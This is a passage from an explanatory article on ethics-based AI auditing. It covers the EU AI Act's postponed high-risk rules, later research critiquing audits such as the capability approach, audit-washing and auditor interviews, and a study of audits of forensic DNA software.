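This makes a voluntary audit compatible with sanctions, but it does nothing about a company that makes no claims. It could even make silence more attractive, because only companies that publish their results risk a fine for getting them wrong. Governments would therefore have to reward companies for taking part, and this is among the eight things that Mökander and Axente ask of policymakers:

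1. Provide working definitions of automated decision-making systems, so that organisations know which systems to audit.
2. Give guidance on conflicts between values, such as accuracy and privacy, and between definitions of fairness.
3. Support standard measures and reporting formats, so that people can compare systems.
4. Help organisations to share good practice and information about past failures.
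5. Create an independent body to oversee the audits.
6. Reward voluntary audits, for example with tax breaks or a public list of organisations that meet particular standards.
7. Promote trust through transparency and accountability, including the penalties for misleading information.
8. Lead by example, by auditing the government's own systems and including ethical criteria in public procurement.

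The oversight body would mainly approve auditing procedures, not individual systems, so it would need less power and fewer staff than an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Governments could also give the job to existing regulators in each industry. The requested guidance on fairness would help the lender with its two groups of 100 applicants, but it would only move the choice from the lender to a public authority. That may still be an improvement, since voters have some influence over a public authority and none over a lender.

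### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, less than three months before the main article appeared. Mökander and Axente described its central requirements for "high-risk" systems as examples of hard governance, meaning legally binding rules. Providers would have to show that a system met the requirements before putting it on the market, and monitor its performance afterwards. Mökander and Axente still saw room for voluntary audits, for systems outside the high-risk category and for companies that wanted to go beyond the legal minimum.

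The Act became law in 2024, but as of December 2026 only part of it applies. The European Union amended it with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions |
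| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, including large language models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions added by the amendment; a transparency rule for certain older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

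The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act now prohibits, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, as of this month, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Its examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) confirms that the postponement covers credit assessment. A lender in the EU therefore has until December 2027 to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although other laws, such as those on data protection, already apply to it.

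One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A high-risk system that conforms to the official European standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one in October 2026, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and are still working on the rest. Even though the general requirements have legal force, someone still has to turn them into criteria that an auditor can check.

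Mökander complained in his thesis that the proposed AI Act contained nothing like a governance audit or a model audit for language models. Legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models to the final Act, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It refers developers to a code of practice instead. Following the code does not give developers the presumption of legal compliance that following a standard would.

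## How later researchers have used and challenged the proposal

Later researchers have reused the 2021 definition of ethics-based auditing but questioned what such audits can achieve. Some object that ethical principles are too vague to audit against. Others warn that a weak audit can make a bad system look trustworthy, or argue that companies should not control the audits of their own systems.

### The definition in later research

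Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024) adopted Mökander and colleagues' definition in *Ethics-based AI auditing*, a systematic review of the research. They contrast it with a definition by Brown and colleagues, in which an audit assesses an algorithm's negative effects on people's rights and interests. In their view, Brown and colleagues' definition starts from consequences, while the 2021 definition starts from duties and rules.

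That contrast is a little too sharp, because auditors in the 2021 proposal also investigate effects. But the two definitions can lead to different audits. Under Brown's definition, an auditor would examine the harm to a refused loan applicant even if the lender had never promised anything about it, whereas under the 2021 definition that harm matters only if it conflicts with the principles in the baseline.

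For their review, Laine and colleagues searched four databases for peer-reviewed work published before March 2022 that combined "auditing" with terms such as "algorithm" or "machine learning". They found 3,331 records, cut these to 343 by reading titles, abstracts and keywords, and then to 110 by reading the full texts. The reference lists of those 110 yielded another 30. Of the resulting 140 studies, they kept the 93 that discussed at least one of the EU expert group's ethical principles or requirements at some length. They then counted how many studies dealt with each principle on a separate, longer list:

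| Principle | Studies, out of 93 |
|---|---|
| Justice and fairness | 83 |
| Transparency | 54 |
| Non-maleficence | 41 |
| Responsibility | 39 |
| Privacy | 25 |
| Trust | 22 |
| Beneficence | 20 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 13 |
| Sustainability, dignity, solidarity | 0 |

Some of these totals differ by one in the text of the review, but the pattern is the same. How the researchers selected studies cannot explain the zero for sustainability, because the EU requirements they used include environmental wellbeing.

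Mökander and colleagues let an organisation choose its own principles, but the research offers much more help with some than with others. A lender would find plenty of tools for auditing bias, but none in these 93 studies for checking whether it had kept a promise to respect its customers' dignity. Laine and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer to study bias because they can measure it and correct it by technical means. Even so, one estimate in the review is that fairness has 21 or more mathematical definitions.

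Of the studies in the review, 31 were meant to help developers, 23 auditors and 16 regulators. None were aimed at the managers of organisations, who have to act on an audit's findings.

### Whether anyone can audit against a principle

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, accept the aims of ethics-based auditing but argue that principles are the wrong standard to audit against. They cite later work by Mökander and his co-authors but not the 2021 article, so their objections concern this kind of auditing in general.

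They first object that principles are vague. A company and its auditor may understand "respect for autonomy" differently and so be unable to agree on whether the system passes. They also doubt that anyone can say what it means for a system to embody a principle, or what an auditor could point to in the lender's software to show that it embodies justice. Measuring fairness statistically avoids this problem, but the company can then pick the most convenient of several incompatible measures without the ethical reflection that the audit was supposed to encourage.

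Their alternative comes from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed for judging how well people's lives are going. Sen and Nussbaum consider what people do and also what they are really free to do and be, which they call capabilities. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

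Whether a technology expands a capability depends on "conversion factors", the personal, social and environmental conditions that let someone use it. A bicycle gives people in the Netherlands more freedom to get around because they have cycle paths, but it does little for someone in a desert. Ratti and Graves therefore want an auditor to ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from an AI system, and how its developers took these into account.

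They apply this to a well-known case from American healthcare. A widely used program estimated patients' health risks from how much had been spent on their care. This made some sense for people who could get the care they needed. But people without good access to care cost less, however sick they were, so the program wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Its developers had assumed that patients had access to healthcare, a conversion factor that many lacked.

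#### The diabetes meals

Ratti and Graves then imagine a company that delivers healthy meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to select patients from their health records. An auditor would look for assumptions about patients' lives at each stage of development:

- **Choosing whom to help.** People who cannot travel to a shop that sells nutritious food are plausible candidates. But if the meals need a freezer and a microwave, homeless people and those in insecure housing may be unable to use them.
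- **Collecting data.** Developers tend to prefer records that export cleanly from hospital systems to scanned documents full of gaps and errors. If the scans come mainly from poorer areas with few services, leaving them out also leaves out the people who live there.
- **Handling missing results.** A patient with no recent blood tests may be ignoring medical advice, may have no transport to the clinic, or may be testing carefully at home without reporting it. Treating all three alike would be a mistake.
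- **Measuring success.** If the company relies on patients' own glucose tests, it assumes a level of knowledge about their health that few people have.

The audit, which Ratti and Graves did not try out, has four steps. The developers document how they built the system, and a program searches the documents for passages relevant to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists inside the company analyse those passages, then meet the developers to discuss changes to the design.

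#### A different baseline or a different audit?

Mökander and colleagues could reply that their procedure works with any coherent and justifiable baseline, including one based on capabilities. The meal company could promise that no patient would miss out for lack of a freezer, and an auditor could check this with the same eight steps. This reply counters the claim that ethics-based auditing must rely on abstract principles. Ratti and Graves present their own method as a form of ethics-based auditing and say it can be used alongside principles and fairness measures.

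The eight steps also largely address how a system can embody a principle. The second step replaces the principle with something measurable, such as the five-point limit on the gap in approval rates, so the auditor doesn't have to find justice in the lender's code.

The objection about vagueness is harder to answer. In the 2021 article, Mökander, Floridi and colleagues tell organisations to define verifiable criteria, but not how to derive them from a principle or how to tell a criterion that reflects the principle from one that is merely convenient. The lender could have chosen a limit of 20 points and passed its first audit. The capability approach offers more practical help here, because auditors who use it ask at every stage what people must already have in order to benefit. At the lender, this might reveal people who never applied because the form works only on a smartphone, and whom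 a comparison of approval rates would miss.

But the capability approach leaves some of the same decisions open. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and thinks governments should secure a minimum level of each for everyone. Ratti and Graves acknowledge that nobody has made clear what the minimum is, and they consider only health in their example. The company would probably still have to decide how much freedom is enough, since they concentrate on internal audits.

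### Audits that give false assurance

Mökander and colleagues present auditing as a remedy for ethics bluewashing, but a company can also use an audit to mislead people. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warned in 2022 of "audit-washing", in which a weak or badly designed audit gives a system credibility it does not deserve.

An audit can expose an empty claim only if someone outside the company learns the result, and this seems to have been rare. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024), which cites the 2021 article, reports interviews held between April and August 2022 with 34 people who audited AI systems or coordinated such audits. The interviewees came from 23 organisations in seven countries, 18 of which audited other companies.

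Almost every audit ended in a technical report, but nearly all the reports were for the client's own use. Publishing a version was mostly hypothetical, and the decision was not up to the auditors. The auditors spent most of their time with technical and governance staff and sought out members of the public in only a few cases.

Many of the auditors also had no specific way to judge whether an audit had succeeded, and some were surprised to be asked. Others counted a finished report, a lower bias score or a client who followed their recommendations as success. One described the pleasure of telling a client that removing 20 inputs had made its model much less biased. Mökander and colleagues hoped for this kind of redesign, although the evidence is the auditor's own account.

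Independence was also weak, because external auditors often sold consulting along with auditing and hoped for more work from the same client. Several had to build models themselves to improve a client's results, which goes well beyond the advice that the 2021 article allows. Schiff and colleagues conclude that most external auditing did not yet meet the usual criteria for independence and open reporting, but they think it is too early to call this a failure. Auditors were working out methods while regulators were still writing the rules. Practice may have changed since 2022.

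#### DNA software that passed its audits

Better standards may not be enough, because an audit can satisfy written requirements and still miss their purpose. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) show this in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a study of audits of software that American crime laboratories use to interpret DNA samples, though these audits are technical tests rather than ethics-based audits.

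The software compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA and calculates how strongly the evidence supports the view that the suspect contributed to the sample. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. In 2020, a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published requirements for these tests, called ASB 018. In one federal case, the judge counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results.

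Jin and colleagues found five public audit reports from four laboratories and compared them with the requirements and aims of ASB 018. They could read all five as meeting the requirements, but none fully met the aims.

One aim was to test the software together with the people who operate it. An analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in a sample, and a wrong estimate can distort the result. Two laboratories instead gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. A New York laboratory did use analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 samples containing DNA from five people. The laboratory said that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain false results, but it did not test whether analysts do so.

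Another aim was to establish which kinds of samples the software could not handle reliably, but none of the audits set such limits. The standard allowed this because it required laboratories to "address" or "consider" important matters without specifying what they had to do, so a laboratory could comply with little or no testing.

The study has clear limits. Only one of the five reports claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three were older than the standard. Where a requirement was ambiguous, the researchers chose the most permissive reading to find out what the standard would allow. A stricter assessor might have failed some of the audits. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, so they know the subject but also have a professional stake in it.

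Even so, the seven criteria in the 2021 article have the same wording problem. "Holistic" and "continuous" describe aims, much as ASB 018 did, so a lender could call its audit holistic after one meeting with a consumer group. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum amount of work and the intermediate steps. For the lender, "consider the effects on people in insecure work" might become "compare approval rates for at least 1,000 applicants on short contracts, and report the difference". Jin and colleagues also want people other than a standard's users to help write it, because users tend to prefer flexibility.

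However, a detailed standard leaves auditors less room to develop methods to suit each system, which Mökander and colleagues wanted them to do. The standard could set a minimum and leave the rest open, though some companies would then do only the minimum.

#### A hiring law in New York

Loose wording remains a problem even when audits are mandatory, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows. The law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, so it is only an analogy for a voluntary scheme. According to earlier research summarised by Jin and colleagues, an audit may comply with the law and still assess bias incompletely. Companies also have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their software.

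That discretion makes the law hard to enforce. If an employer publishes no audit, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has broken the law or has decided that its tool is exempt. AstraZeneca also struggled to decide which systems its principles covered, but the consequences were internal. Outsiders can learn even less from a missing audit in a voluntary scheme, because the company was not required to have one.

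### Who controls a voluntary audit

Demand for voluntary audits may depend on the law. Schiff and colleagues collected 324 remarks about why companies have their AI systems audited. Regulation came up in 104 of them, more than any other motive, and reputation in 69. The interviewees mentioned the EU AI Act most often, although it was still a proposal in 2022. If companies were often having voluntary audits because they expected compulsory ones, the postponement of the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 may have weakened the case for voluntary audits in the meantime.

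Some researchers object more to the company's control over the audit than to the audit being voluntary. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) criticises laws and proposals that rely on audits "commissioned, executed, paid for and controlled by the companies being targeted". One supporter of internal audits had cited corporate reporting on environmental, social and governance matters as a model, but the paper argues that experience with such reporting is in many ways evidence against internal audits.

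The 2021 definition allows a company's own staff to do the auditing, which is the arrangement that *Outsider Oversight* criticises. But Mökander and colleagues also called for regulators to authorise independent agencies, so they shared some of the concern.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, calls for outside auditors to have deep and secure access to confidential information at the leading AI developers, similar to the access Mökander and colleagues had proposed. But it makes outside scrutiny part of its definition of an audit, whereas the 2021 article treats such scrutiny as one option.

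The disagreement is mainly about what to accept until better institutions exist. Mökander and colleagues think that imperfect audits can make a real difference, while critics of audit-washing think they can be worse than none. Both can be right, depending on how the company uses the result. A lender that audits itself privately and fixes what it finds may help its applicants and misleads nobody. But if the audit is weak and the lender cites it to customers or a regulator as proof that its software is fair, it can do real damage.

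Legal powers would not solve every problem of access either, because a regulator cannot force a company to hand over records that it never kept. Many of the companies that Schiff and colleagues heard about had no basic inventory of their models, or could not say where their data had come from. One auditor said that clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits".
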